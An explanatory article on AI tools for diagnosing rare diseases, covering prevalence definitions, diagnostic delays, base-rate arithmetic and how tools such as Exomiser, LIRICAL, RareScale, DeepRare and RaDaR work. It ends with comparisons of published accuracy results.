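# AI Diagnostic Assistants and Rare Diseases

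## Why are rare diseases hard for both clinicians and software?

AI diagnostic assistants are programs that take a description of a patient and return the diseases that might explain it. Rare diseases are an obvious use for them because there are thousands of these conditions, from cystic fibrosis to disorders that doctors have described in a single family, and no clinician can know them all. *How many rare diseases are there?* (Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues, 2020) points out that most clinicians are unlikely to have any experience of the vast majority. Software can store information on all these diseases, but their rarity also leaves it few examples to learn from and makes any single rare diagnosis improbable before there is evidence from the patient.

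### What counts as rare

The legal definitions of rare disease come from laws that encourage companies to develop drugs for small markets. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000) covers life-threatening or chronically debilitating conditions that affect at most 5 in 10,000 people, or 1 in 2,000. The EU's new pharmaceutical regulation keeps both criteria, according to JD Supra's *Getting ready for the EU pharma package*. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 instead covers conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country, a limit that has tightened as the population has grown. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit at 86 per 100,000 when the act passed, or about 1 in 1,160. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* now puts it at about 1 in 1,600.

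Whether a disease is rare also depends on the place. Haendel and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is rare in the United States but among the ten leading causes of death worldwide. A diagnostic tool that applies one country's prevalence rates in another will start from the wrong odds.

There is no agreed count of rare diseases. Regulators and patient groups often cite about 7,000. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) report in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* that Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, listed 6,527 in its July 2025 release. Haendel and colleagues merged several databases, kept only the most specific entries and counted 10,393 diseases, of which 4,023 appeared in only one source.

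Most of the gap comes from splitting diseases into subtypes. Bardet–Biedl syndrome, for instance, has many numbered genetic forms that look alike in the clinic, so it can be counted once or many times. Lucano and colleagues argue for counting clinical pictures, since a list that mixes broad and narrow entries can count the same disease repeatedly. That seems right for a doctor seeing a patient, but a genetics laboratory needs the finer list. Anyone scoring a diagnostic tool's answers faces the same choice. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, accepted any form of Bardet–Biedl syndrome as correct because they had given the tools no genetic data.

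### Rare singly, common together

Estimates of how many people have a rare disease run from 3.5% to 8% of the population. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues made the most transparent estimate by adding up Orphanet's figures for 3,585 diseases. For many of these, Orphanet records only a range, such as 1–5 per 10,000, so the team added up the low ends and the high ends separately, which gave 3.5% and 5.9%. They left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, along with 1,719 diseases that had no usable figure, and they think the true share is probably higher.

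The older figure of 6–8% is less well supported. EU ministers gave it as the share of people affected at some point in their lives, not the share affected today. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues traced it through French documents from the early 1990s to American publications. The original source, a 1989 commission report, contained no analysis to support its estimates. The figure may still be roughly right. Lucano and colleagues cite a newer range of 329–624 million people, about 4% to 7.6% of a world population of 8.2 billion.

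Counts from health records are lower, at 2.0% in Western Australia and 1.5% in Hong Kong, but those studies covered only 467 diseases. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 4.8%, but this does not confirm a higher prevalence because the team applied Orphanet's largely European and worldwide rates to the South African population.

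If a practice has 2,000 patients who resemble the general population, a disease that affects 1 person in 50,000 should turn up, on average, in only one of every 25 such practices. But all rare diseases together, which affect 3.5–5.9% of people, should turn up in 70 to 118 of each practice's patients.

Those 70 to 118 patients are concentrated in a small share of the catalogued diseases. In the Orphanet data, 149 diseases account for about four-fifths of all patients, and 390 account for more than 98%. Another 2,840 diseases are known only from reports of single cases or families. Together they affect an estimated 1.2 people per 100,000, or 0.024 patients in the practice. A diligent doctor could learn to recognise many of the more common rare diseases, but nobody could learn to recognise all 2,840 of these.

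Rare diseases are hard for software too, because there is little data on them. Of those 2,840 diseases, 2,496 are documented only in individual case reports, which cover 85,680 patients in all, or about 34 per disease. Hospital records add little, because hospital codes rarely single these diseases out. Lucano and colleagues found an exact match in ICD-10, the most widely used coding system, for only 6.4% of Orphanet's disorders. A developer who searches a hospital's records for patients with a given rare disease will often find them under a broader label.

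### The wait for a diagnosis

EURORDIS, an alliance of patient organisations, ran the largest recent European survey of diagnostic delay. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) analysed its answers from 6,507 people in 41 countries. The wait from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis averaged 4.7 years, but the median was nine months. The quarter of patients who waited more than five years raise the average, so the "five-year odyssey" cited in many introductions describes a large minority rather than the typical patient.

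Patients whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited a median of 5.3 years for a diagnosis. Across the whole survey, 22% of patients consulted eight or more health professionals, and 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which the survey defined broadly to include cases where doctors blamed a psychological cause or did not take the symptoms seriously. Even among those diagnosed within a year, 62% reported a misdiagnosis. The rarity of the disease made no significant difference to the wait, even for diseases rarer than 1 in 100,000.

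Other sources vary a good deal:

| Source | Patients | Average delay | Other findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faye and colleagues, Europe | 6,507 | 4.7 years | 25% waited over 5 years |
| Registry in Campania, Italy | 7,909 | 3.4 years | 46% waited over 1 year |
| Six centres in Galicia, Spain | 324 | 4.8 years | about a third waited 5 years or more |

The Italian figures come from *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, and the Galician ones from a study summarised in *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher average from earlier literature, 6.2 years and six to eight clinicians per patient. Rates of wrong diagnosis also vary widely, from 27% of children in an Australian study to nearly 73% of adults in China, according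 to *ZebraMap*.

Some of this spread must come from how researchers find their patients. EURORDIS recruited through patient groups and Facebook advertisements, which may attract people with a grievance, whereas a registry includes whoever is registered. These averages also leave out people who still have no diagnosis. Lucano and colleagues write that, in the experience of expert centres, this could be up to half of all patients with a rare disease.

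### Why the first visit matters most

Patients cause little of the delay. In the European survey, they took an average of five months to see a professional, and the remaining 4.3 years came afterwards. Most of that time seems to pass before anyone suspects the right disease. Chen and colleagues examined the records of 113 patients at two Chinese hospitals and found an average of 46 months between first symptoms and first suspicion of the final diagnosis. Forty of those months passed before the patient reached the specialist centre, although 96% had already seen doctors elsewhere. In Spain, *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases* compared the stages of the journey for 1,216 patients and found that waiting more than six months for a referral after the first medical visit contributed most to the delay.

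*RareLens* (2026), by a different team with the same leading surnames, Chen and Zhou, describes how rare diseases get missed. At a first visit, the doctor uses the patient's age, sex, history and physical examination to form a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings. For a tired child with an enlarged liver, the list might run from a viral infection to Gaucher disease, a rare metabolic disorder. If the rare disease is not on the list, nobody orders the test that would reveal it. The child then receives care designed for common illnesses, and each later doctor starts from the earlier conclusion.

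The list is based on the patient's phenotype, meaning the observable findings, which here are the tiredness and the enlarged liver. Early in a rare disease, the phenotype often looks like that of a common illness, so a doctor who thinks of the common illness first will usually be right.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate of a disease is how common it is among the patients in question before anyone considers their findings, such as 1 in 50,000. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a finding. In its odds form it reads:

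**odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who have it.

Suppose that 90% of patients with a 1-in-50,000 disease have a certain rash, and that 1% of everyone else has it too. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 1 = 90, which makes the rash a very strong clue. But it raises the odds of the disease only from 1:49,999 to 90:49,999, a probability of about 1 in 560. A doctor who never considers the disease will therefore miss it in about 1 of every 560 patients with the rash.

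If the findings are independent, a second one of the same strength multiplies the odds by 90 again and brings the probability to about 14%. A third brings it to about 94%. Findings that tend to occur together add less. A rare diagnosis therefore usually depends on several findings, and a first visit may reveal only one.

### Measuring a tool

The same arithmetic applies to software. RareLens includes a screening model that uses first-visit information to flag patients who may have a rare disease of any kind. Chen and colleagues report that the model flagged 77.8% of patients who had a rare disease (its sensitivity) and did not flag 93.5% of those who didn't (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 81.8% had a rare disease (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

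The positive predictive value (PPV) would be much lower in general practice, because about 27% of the cases in the team's dataset had a rare disease, a far higher share than a family doctor would see. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 2,000 patients at two base rates.

| | 27% have a rare disease | 5% have a rare disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a rare disease | 544 | 100 |
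| Of these, flagged | 423 | 78 |
| Patients without one, but flagged | 95 | 124 |
| PPV | 82% | 39% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but the second includes more people who are healthy or have common illnesses, so the tool raises more false alarms. The second column may even overstate the tool's performance, since the test cases came from published case reports and hospital records, and sensitivity and specificity could differ among people with vaguer complaints.

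Tools that return a list need another measure, top-k recall, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. When Reese and colleagues ran the program Exomiser on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of them, in the top three in 46.3% and in the top ten in 58.5%. Researchers calculate top-k recall on patients who have a rare disease, so it doesn't measure what the tool would suggest for someone with an ordinary virus.

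### The tools and their two errors

Four kinds of tool are in use:

- Phenotype matchers, such as Exomiser, compare a coded list of the patient's findings with the recorded profile of each disease.
- Large language models (LLMs), which developers train on great quantities of text, read a case description in ordinary prose and write out a list of diagnoses.
- Some systems put an LLM in charge of other tools; DeepRare, which *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes, draws on more than 40 specialised tools as well as current reference sources.
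- Image classifiers match a photograph or scan, for example of a face or a patch of skin, to the diseases in their training set.

Any of these tools can fail in two ways. Under-suggestion means leaving out a rare disease, or ranking it too low, when the findings make it worth considering. In the rash example, a tool would be under-suggesting if it omitted the disease after three strong findings. Over-suggestion means raising a rare disease when its probability and seriousness do not justify the resulting follow-up.

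The second definition includes seriousness because no single probability works as a cut-off. A 1-in-560 chance of a harmless condition does not warrant a genetic test, but the same chance of a treatable disease that kills within weeks may well warrant a cheap blood test. A tool would be right to mention that disease, even though 559 out of 560 such patients would not have it.

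## How do diagnostic tools arrive at a rare diagnosis from little data?

Diagnostic tools work around the shortage of patients in two ways. Some need no example cases because they compare the patient with experts' written descriptions of each disease. Others learn from example cases, so their developers have to find enough real ones or create artificial ones.

This section uses an invented patient, a nine-year-old girl with undiagnosed Bardet–Biedl syndrome, to show how each tool works. She has obesity, a squint, delayed development and rod–cone dystrophy, a disease of the retina that begins with poor night vision.

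### Comparing findings with a profile

Before a phenotype matcher can use a note that the girl bumps into furniture at dusk, a person or a program must translate it into the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary that runs from broad terms to narrow ones. "Polar cataract", for instance, sits below "cataract", which sits below "abnormality of the eye". Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, counted 13,182 HPO terms for abnormalities and 7,623 rare diseases with profiles. Curators compile the profiles from published research and note, where they can, how often each feature occurs.

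A disease profile can be based on a handful of patients, which is why these tools can work for very rare diseases. The profile of Meckel syndrome type 7 lists a heart defect that two of seven patients had. That is 29%, but with only seven patients the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

Exomiser takes each of the girl's findings and looks for the most similar feature in a disease's profile. Switzerland Omics' *PhenoDigm algorithm*, which reconstructs some of the steps, gives the score for a pair of terms as:

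**pair score = √(overlap × information)**

The overlap is the number of HPO terms that lie above both findings, divided by the number that lie above either one (each finding counts as lying above itself). The information is the negative logarithm of the share of all database entries that fall under the nearest term covering both findings. "Abnormality of the eye" covers many entries, so two findings that share only this term get little credit.

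Suppose a rival disease causes obesity, delayed development and cataracts. Of these, cataracts are the closest match for rod–cone dystrophy. If the two terms share 3 of 8 ancestors, and their nearest shared term covers 1 in 20 entries, the pair scores √(3/8 × 3.0), or 1.1. Rod–cone dystrophy matched with itself has an overlap of 1. If it accounts for 1 in 900 entries, that match scores √(1 × 6.8), or 2.6. The other scores in the table are invented in the same way.

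| Finding | Perfect match | Bardet–Biedl syndrome | Rival disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rod–cone dystrophy | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Obesity | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Squint | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Delayed development | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 8.6 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

Exomiser's final score, from 0 to 1, is the average of two percentages. The rival disease's total is 69% of a perfect total, and its best single match (2.2) is 85% of the best possible match (2.6), so it scores 0.77. Bardet–Biedl syndrome scores 1. These scores rank the diseases, but 0.77 does not mean the patient has a 77% chance of having the rival disease.

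Exomiser is mainly used for patients whose DNA has been sequenced. According to Genomics England, which uses Exomiser in its rare-disease pipeline, the tool gives each gene a phenotype score and a variant score. The variant score reflects how rare and how damaging the patient's variants in that gene appear to be. A statistical model then combines the two scores.

The phenotype score matters a great deal because sequencing finds tens of thousands of variants in anyone. In *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*, Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues (2020) ran Exomiser on 134 people with inherited retinal disease. It ranked the right variant first in 74% of them, but in only 3% when the team withheld the patients' clinical findings. Even a crude description helps, since the team used only one to six standard HPO terms for each clinical diagnosis.

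If Bardet–Biedl syndrome were missing from the database, Exomiser could not name it from the girl's findings alone. With her DNA, it might still find the gene, which would give a laboratory something to investigate but not yet a diagnosis. Exomiser also compares her findings with those of mice and zebrafish that have a fault in the same gene, so an obese mouse with a failing retina would raise that gene's score. If a gene has no such data, Exomiser uses evidence from genes whose proteins interact with that gene's protein. *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes* describes a test of this fallback, in which researchers deleted the known link between disease and gene before each run.

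### Multiplying likelihood ratios

LIRICAL uses the same HPO profiles but returns a probability, which it calculates with Bayes' rule. For each finding, it divides the share of patients with a given disease who have the finding by the average share across all the other diseases in the catalogue.

Suppose 90% of patients with a disease have a certain finding, and that 13 of the other 7,622 diseases also cause it, each in half of patients. The average frequency of the finding across the other diseases is 13 × 0.5 ÷ 7,622, or 0.085%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 ÷ 0.085, or more than 1,000.

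The software also needs a starting probability for each disease, and by default it uses the same one for all of them. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) gives this as 1 in 8,297, because the catalogue contained 8,297 diseases that year. The likelihood ratios below come from an example in LIRICAL's documentation and are used here in place of those for Bardet–Biedl syndrome.

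| Finding added | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.012% |
| Rod–cone dystrophy | 45.4 | 0.5% |
| Obesity | 62.6 | 25% |
| Squint | 16.6 | 85% |
| Delayed development | 6.8 | 97.5% |

The rival disease does much worse in LIRICAL than in Exomiser, because LIRICAL can treat an inexact match as evidence against a disease, while Exomiser gives it partial credit. If the rival has the same ratios for obesity and delayed development, and each eye finding counts as a distant match with a ratio of 0.127 (also from the documentation), its probability is below 0.1%.

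The result also depends heavily on how the doctor codes the findings. If the doctor enters narrowed retinal blood vessels, one sign of the girl's eye disease, instead of rod–cone dystrophy, the probability of the diagnosis drops from 97.5% to 52%. In the documentation's example, that finding has only a distant match, with a ratio of 1.27. If the doctor keeps the original four findings but adds eczema, and nothing in the disease's profile resembles it, LIRICAL divides the odds by 100 and the probability drops to 28%. LIRICAL also treats all findings as independent, so entering two descriptions of the same retinal damage counts it twice.

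Robinson and colleagues chose 1/100 as a floor so that one stray finding could not rule out a disease. They set a harsher penalty of 1/1,000 for a finding that curators have recorded as absent from the disease. For example, a displaced lens counts strongly against Loeys–Dietz syndrome type 4, which otherwise resembles Marfan syndrome.

A doctor's suspicion can make up for some of the missing detail. Beckwith and colleagues built an extension, ClintLR, that lets the user raise the starting probability of a whole group of diseases. If the girl's doctor suspects one of the 22 forms of Bardet–Biedl syndrome and multiplies the starting probability of each by six, the 52% rises to about 87%. If the suspicion is wrong, this adjustment can lower the right disease's rank.

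None of these probabilities would hold in a family doctor's practice. LIRICAL's calculation assumes that the patient has some genetic disease, which is reasonable for someone already awaiting sequencing. Robinson and colleagues suggest using Orphanet's prevalence figures as starting probabilities in general care, but the likelihood ratios would have to change too. A ratio of 62.6 for obesity is possible only if no more than 1.6% of the comparison group is obese. If a fifth of the children in a practice are obese, the ratio can be at most 5. With that ratio and a starting probability of 1 in 100,000, the girl's probability falls from 97.5% to about 20%, before correcting the ratios for squint and delayed development.

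LIRICAL can rank a disease whose gene is unknown, because it needs only a list of the disease's features. The 2019 catalogue had 2,431 such diseases. LIRICAL can't rank a disease without such a list. It calculates each disease's probability separately, so all the probabilities can be low, and a doctor can take that as a warning that none of the diseases fits. When Robinson and colleagues entered random findings, the average probability of the top candidate was close to zero.

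The warning fails if the catalogue contains a close relative of the missing disease. If Bardet–Biedl syndrome were missing, the tool might give the girl a high probability of Alström syndrome, which also combines obesity with retinal disease. Incomplete disease profiles cause a similar but milder problem. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* found that matching improved after experts filled in the profiles of those diseases.

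### What a language model has read

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, rather than giving it a table of diseases. Each prediction slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, so texts that mention obesity, night blindness and Bardet–Biedl syndrome together strengthen the association among them. When a doctor later describes the girl in ordinary prose, the model produces the disease names that best fit the description.

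A model has a fair chance of recalling Bardet–Biedl syndrome, because textbooks and journals have discussed it for decades. A disease described in only one family may appear in a single article, and the model may retain almost nothing from it. Even if it retains something, it may suggest a better-known disease instead, because the same symptoms will have appeared thousands of times with other diseases' names. When a model leaves out a disease, it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether it never learned the disease or favored better-known ones.

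How often a disease appears in text is also a poor guide to how common it is. Doctors publish case reports about surprising patients and rarely about common illnesses such as colds. An LLM's training data can therefore include more about a striking rare disease than its prevalence would suggest, but not about one with unremarkable symptoms.

The broadest test of what LLMs have retained is *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025). The researchers gave six models the names of 10,892 diseases from Orphanet and asked them to list each disease's main features and causal genes, not to make diagnoses. The models were GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, which are commercial, and Phi-4, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all six. The researchers converted the answers into HPO terms and standard gene names and compared them with the curated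 records.

The models reproduced little of what the curators had recorded, but did better on genes than on features. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 recalled more than 60% of the gene associations. One likely reason is that authors repeat a gene's short, standard name exactly but may describe the same feature in many ways.

However, many of the wrong features were close to the right ones. The researchers replaced LIRICAL's curated disease profiles with the models' lists and ran it on the records of 8,000 patients. It ranked diseases almost as well as it did with the curated profiles, although its accuracy in pinpointing the diagnosis remained limited. The similar performance suggests that the models had learned roughly what many diseases look like. The test doesn't show whether they had done so for diseases with hardly any literature, since few of the 8,000 patients are likely to have had one.

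If a disease is missing from an LLM's training text, the model will still write a fluent list of diagnoses. It may name the closest well-known disease, and the answer may give no sign that the right one is missing. LIRICAL's low probabilities at least hint to the doctor that the right disease may not be on the list.

### RareScale: borrowing from an expert system

One remedy is to have an older kind of program teach the LLM. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, built a system called RareScale around a descendant of Internist-1, a diagnostic program from the 1970s. Medical experts had scored each link between a disease and a finding from 1 to 5, once for how often the finding occurs in the disease and once for how strongly it points to it. RareScale turns those scores into training data and then into suggestions:

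1. A simulator picks a rare disease and invents a patient. It draws age and sex, then risk factors, then symptoms, starting with the most frequent, and marks each symptom present or absent. It keeps the patient only if the expert system ranks the chosen disease first.
2. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the list of symptoms into a chat between a patient and a clinician. The patient may mention at most three findings per message.
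3. A small LLM, a version of Llama 3.1, trains on these chats and learns to name up to five rare diseases that might explain each one.
4. A large general-purpose LLM receives a new chat together with the small model's candidates. Its instructions tell it to write its own list of five diagnoses first, ignoring the candidates, and then to consider them. It picks a final five from the two lists and may reject every rare candidate.

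The last step exists because the expert system contains no common diseases. In the girl's case, the large model might first list ordinary obesity and an underactive thyroid. The small model might add Bardet–Biedl syndrome, if its training covered the disease, and the large model would then decide whether to keep it on the list.

The team cut the simulator's list from 630 diseases to 575 by dropping any disease for which fewer than 50 of 200 attempts produced a usable patient. They excluded these diseases, including Friedreich's ataxia, because such diseases are usually impossible to identify from symptoms alone.

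On chats that GPT-4o had written, the small model's suggestions raised GPT-4o's top-5 recall from 56.8% to 74.4%. When a separate GPT-4o prompt supplied the rare candidates instead, recall was 52.7%, slightly worse than with no added candidates, so the gain came from what the small model had learned.

The small model had named the right disease in 88.8% of these chats, so the large model must have rejected a correct suggestion in at least 14% of them. Each of these rejections was a mistake here because every simulated patient had a rare disease. In a clinic, the same caution could spare many people needless testing. Schumacher and colleagues wanted a system that balances rare diseases against common ones, but their test included no patients with common diseases, so it could not measure that balance.

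I would be more worried about the wording of the chats.

The small model trained only on GPT-4o's chats found the disease in 88.0% of other GPT-4o chats but in just 44.2% of Claude's, although both sets came from the same expert system. Adding Claude's chats to the training data raised the success rate on Claude's chats to 77.8%. Real patients describe symptoms in their own ways, and the team did not test on real conversations.

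In the experiments, about 40 to 50 example chats per disease worked as well as 100, and fewer worked worse. Diseases that Orphanet documents only through individual case reports have about 34 recorded patients each, so even a complete collection of those patients would often be too small.

The small model can name only the 575 diseases it was trained on. If a patient has any other disease, it will suggest the most similar ones from that set, and the correct diagnosis can come only from the large model, without the small model's help.

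### DeepRare: looking things up

DeepRare can consult outside sources while it works on a case, so it relies less on what its LLM has memorised about rare diseases. A central LLM receives the patient's description, coded findings and any genetic results. It passes them to specialised tools and uses their output to write a ranked list of diagnoses, with links to the evidence for each.

For the girl, the system would use HPO terms for her four findings to search for published cases like hers. A case report of a patient with both obesity and rod–cone dystrophy could put Bardet–Biedl syndrome on the list even if the LLM would not have suggested it on its own. The doctor could then read the report to check the suggestion. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports that specialists who reviewed DeepRare's chains of reasoning agreed with 95.4% of them. That is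 reassuring about the citations, but a chain of reasoning can cite real evidence and still lead to the wrong disease.

DeepRare's performance depends on which sources are available when it runs. When Chen and colleagues, who traced the delays of 113 Chinese patients, ran it in May 2026, one of its tools, PubCaseFinder, was offline, and they had only part of the original collection of similar cases. DeepRare took 5 to 10 minutes per patient, which made it impractical to run on their largest test set, which had more than 10,000 cases.

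A search may find a disease that is missing from the LLM's training text, such as one that researchers described last month, without any retraining. If none of the sources cover the disease, DeepRare has to rely on what the LLM learned in training. It can then gather credible evidence for a similar disease, which may make the wrong answer more persuasive.

### RaDaR: inventing the missing patients

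Chen and colleagues trained their model, RaDaR, on 49,170 real cases from published reports and 104,666 synthetic ones, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

To create a synthetic patient, the program starts with Orphanet's list of a disease's features, which labels each one by how often it occurs. It selects up to three main features from the frequent ones, then draws others at random in proportion to their frequency. For Bardet–Biedl syndrome, the main features might be rod–cone dystrophy and obesity.

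Next, it makes the patient's features less clear-cut by replacing a few precise terms with vaguer ones, swapping in a few features from similar diseases and sometimes leaving features out, as a hurried doctor might. GPT-4o then writes up the case without being given the diagnosis, so that it doesn't describe a textbook case. In a second round, it gets the diagnosis and corrects anything implausible. The team made 30 sets of features for each disease in this way.

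RaDaR also learned to reason from a case to a diagnosis by training on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote out for every case. When DeepSeek-R1 got a diagnosis wrong, the team gave it the correct one and had it try again. In some of the training examples, DeepSeek-R1 was therefore justifying a diagnosis it had already been given, which may teach RaDaR to sound more certain than the findings allow.

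To find out whether the synthetic patients helped, the team trained a smaller model with and without them:

- On diseases with no real training cases, synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points. The gain shrank as the number of real cases grew.
- A model that trained only on synthetic cases reached 39.08% accuracy, against 37.58% for one that trained only on real cases.
- Among diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, real cases covered 3.5% and the combined set covered 32.84%.

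Training on synthetic patients gave nearly the same results as training on real ones. But the synthetic set covered far more diseases, so this does not show that a synthetic patient is as useful for training as a real one.

Adding more synthetic cases per disease kept improving accuracy, but slowly. Accuracy rose with the number of cases raised to the power 0.082, so each doubling multiplied it by about 1.06, and going from 1 case per disease to 30 multiplied it by about 1.3. This is also the most direct evidence here that an LLM's recall of a disease depends on how often the disease appears in its training.

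Even so, nearly 2,000 rare diseases have no training cases of either kind. Orphanet lists no features for them, so the program cannot make synthetic cases. The smaller model improved somewhat on diseases without synthetic cases, perhaps because it had become better at weighing findings in general, but it stayed less accurate on them than on the others.

A synthetic case is in effect a database entry rewritten as a narrative. Exomiser, LIRICAL and RaDaR all draw on Orphanet or the HPO, so they are likely to miss many of the same diagnoses. If all three give a doctor the same answer, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent tools would be.

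Real hospital records can supply details that those databases lack. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained their model, RareSeek-R1, on 149,341 texts, including 48,852 records of patients with a firm diagnosis. They also connected it to a database linking variants, genes, features and diseases, which curators can update without retraining the model. Few hospitals have that many records, and a hospital's records will also lack any disease that none of its patients had.

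### Learning a disease from a few pictures

Image classifiers may also have little data to learn from, sometimes only a few photographs of people with a given syndrome. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large collection of other pictures. A network for faces can learn from ordinary portraits how the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw varies, and one for skin can learn about colour, borders and texture from common conditions. The network then only has to learn from the few rare pictures which combination of these traits marks the disease.

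Developers can also make more training examples from the pictures they have by flipping, cropping and relighting them. They show pictures of rare diseases more often during training so that the common classes don't dominate. The edited copies make the network less sensitive to some differences in how pictures were taken, but they don't add new patients. If all the pictures of a syndrome come from one clinic or one ethnic group, the network may learn to recognize the lighting or the ancestry along with the disease.

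Some systems compare a patient's photograph with a labelled collection instead of choosing from a fixed list of diseases. They convert each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar faces getting similar numbers, and look for the closest matches. Adding a new disease then requires only one labelled photograph.

A standard classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the diseases it was trained on, so it must give a patient with any other disease one of those labels, sometimes with high confidence. A system that compares pictures can instead report that nothing in its collection is close, if its developers have set a sensible cut-off. It can also find that two undiagnosed patients look alike, which may be the first clue that they share a disease nobody has described. A photograph of the face of the girl with Bardet–Biedl syndrome would show her squint but not her retina or her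 delayed development, so a face classifier would lack her most telling finding.

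## How often do the tools name the right rare disease?

OpenAI's GPT-5 models ranked the right rare disease first in 90% of cases in one test and 17% in another. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues found the 90% rate using short, standardised descriptions of 40 diseases. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) found the 17% rate among 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people still undiagnosed after a standard medical work-up.

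The table adds one result from Yang and colleagues and two more from Nguyen and colleagues. The models had no access to diagnostic software.

| Cases | Model | Right disease ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 standardised descriptions | ChatGPT-5.0 | 90% |
| 283 full hospital records | GPT-5 | 57.8% |
| 370 published cases, as lists of findings | GPT-5.4 | 35.1% |
| 873 published cases, as lists of findings | GPT-5.4 | 22.9% |
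| 515 Undiagnosed Diseases Network patients | GPT-5.3 | 16.7% |

The two newest models have the three lowest scores. They are unlikely to be worse at diagnosis than GPT-5, so the difference probably comes mostly from the cases they were tested on. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, by many of the same researchers, in which LLMs working alone averaged 35.4%. The scores vary so much that this average is a poor guide to what any one clinic would see. This section includes no models from the second half of 2026, so the scores may understate what the latest ones can do.

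### Exomiser against the language models

Reese and colleagues, whose team includes developers of Exomiser, ran the main direct comparison between a phenotype matcher and LLMs. Their 5,213 patients came from 726 publications and had 378 genetic diseases. Curators had recorded each patient's findings as HPO terms, an average of 16 per patient. Exomiser received these terms, and the LLMs received a short description that a program generated from them. None of the tools received genetic data.

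The best of seven LLMs, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. Exomiser's lead was larger on longer lists. It had the right disease in its top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview. Exomiser led both for patients with few coded findings and for those with many.

*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), by a related team, reports tests of GPT-4o on 4,917 cases from the same collection in ten languages. The August 2024 version ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine languages. Language seems to make little difference, at least for these ten widely used ones. However, experts had translated or checked every term, so the result may not hold for hurried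 clinical notes in Czech or Turkish.

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Reese's team on the same collection. They report that their model, RaDaR, scored 48.17% and was more accurate than any LLM or phenotype matcher they tried, including Exomiser. However, their "accuracy" is top-5 recall, so it can't be compared with Exomiser's 35.5%.

Reese's figures give a rough estimate of Exomiser's top-5 recall. Exomiser placed the right disease in its top three in 46.3% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%, so ranks four to ten added 12.2 percentage points. An average share for ranks four and five would be 12.2 × 2/7, or 3.5 points, giving a top-5 recall of 49.8%, slightly higher than RaDaR's score. The true figure is probably higher, because earlier ranks normally add more than later ones.

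Exomiser therefore almost certainly did worse in Chen's run than in Reese's, or RaDaR would not have come out ahead. Different scoring rules could explain the difference. The cases may also have differed, since Chen and colleagues give the number of cases as 5,213 in their text and 5,627 in a table.

Yang and colleagues tested their model, RareSeek-R1, on the same 5,213 cases. When they ran Exomiser, it ranked the right disease first in 27.0% of cases, over 440 fewer cases than in Reese's run.

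| Study | Measure | Exomiser | LLM alone | LLM with a database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reese and colleagues | Top-1 | 35.5% | 23.6% (o1-preview) | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Top-1 | 27.0% | 21.0% (RareSeek-R1) | 41.4% (RareSeek-R1) |
| Chen and colleagues | Top-5 | Below 48.2% | 48.2% (RaDaR) | – |

In each study, the team's own tool came first. This can happen without cheating, because developers know how to get the best out of their own software and have less reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's. A comparison by an independent team that applied one scoring rule to every tool would therefore be more informative than another developer's comparison.

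In both studies that report top-1 figures, Exomiser ranks the right disease first more often than an LLM working alone from these coded findings.

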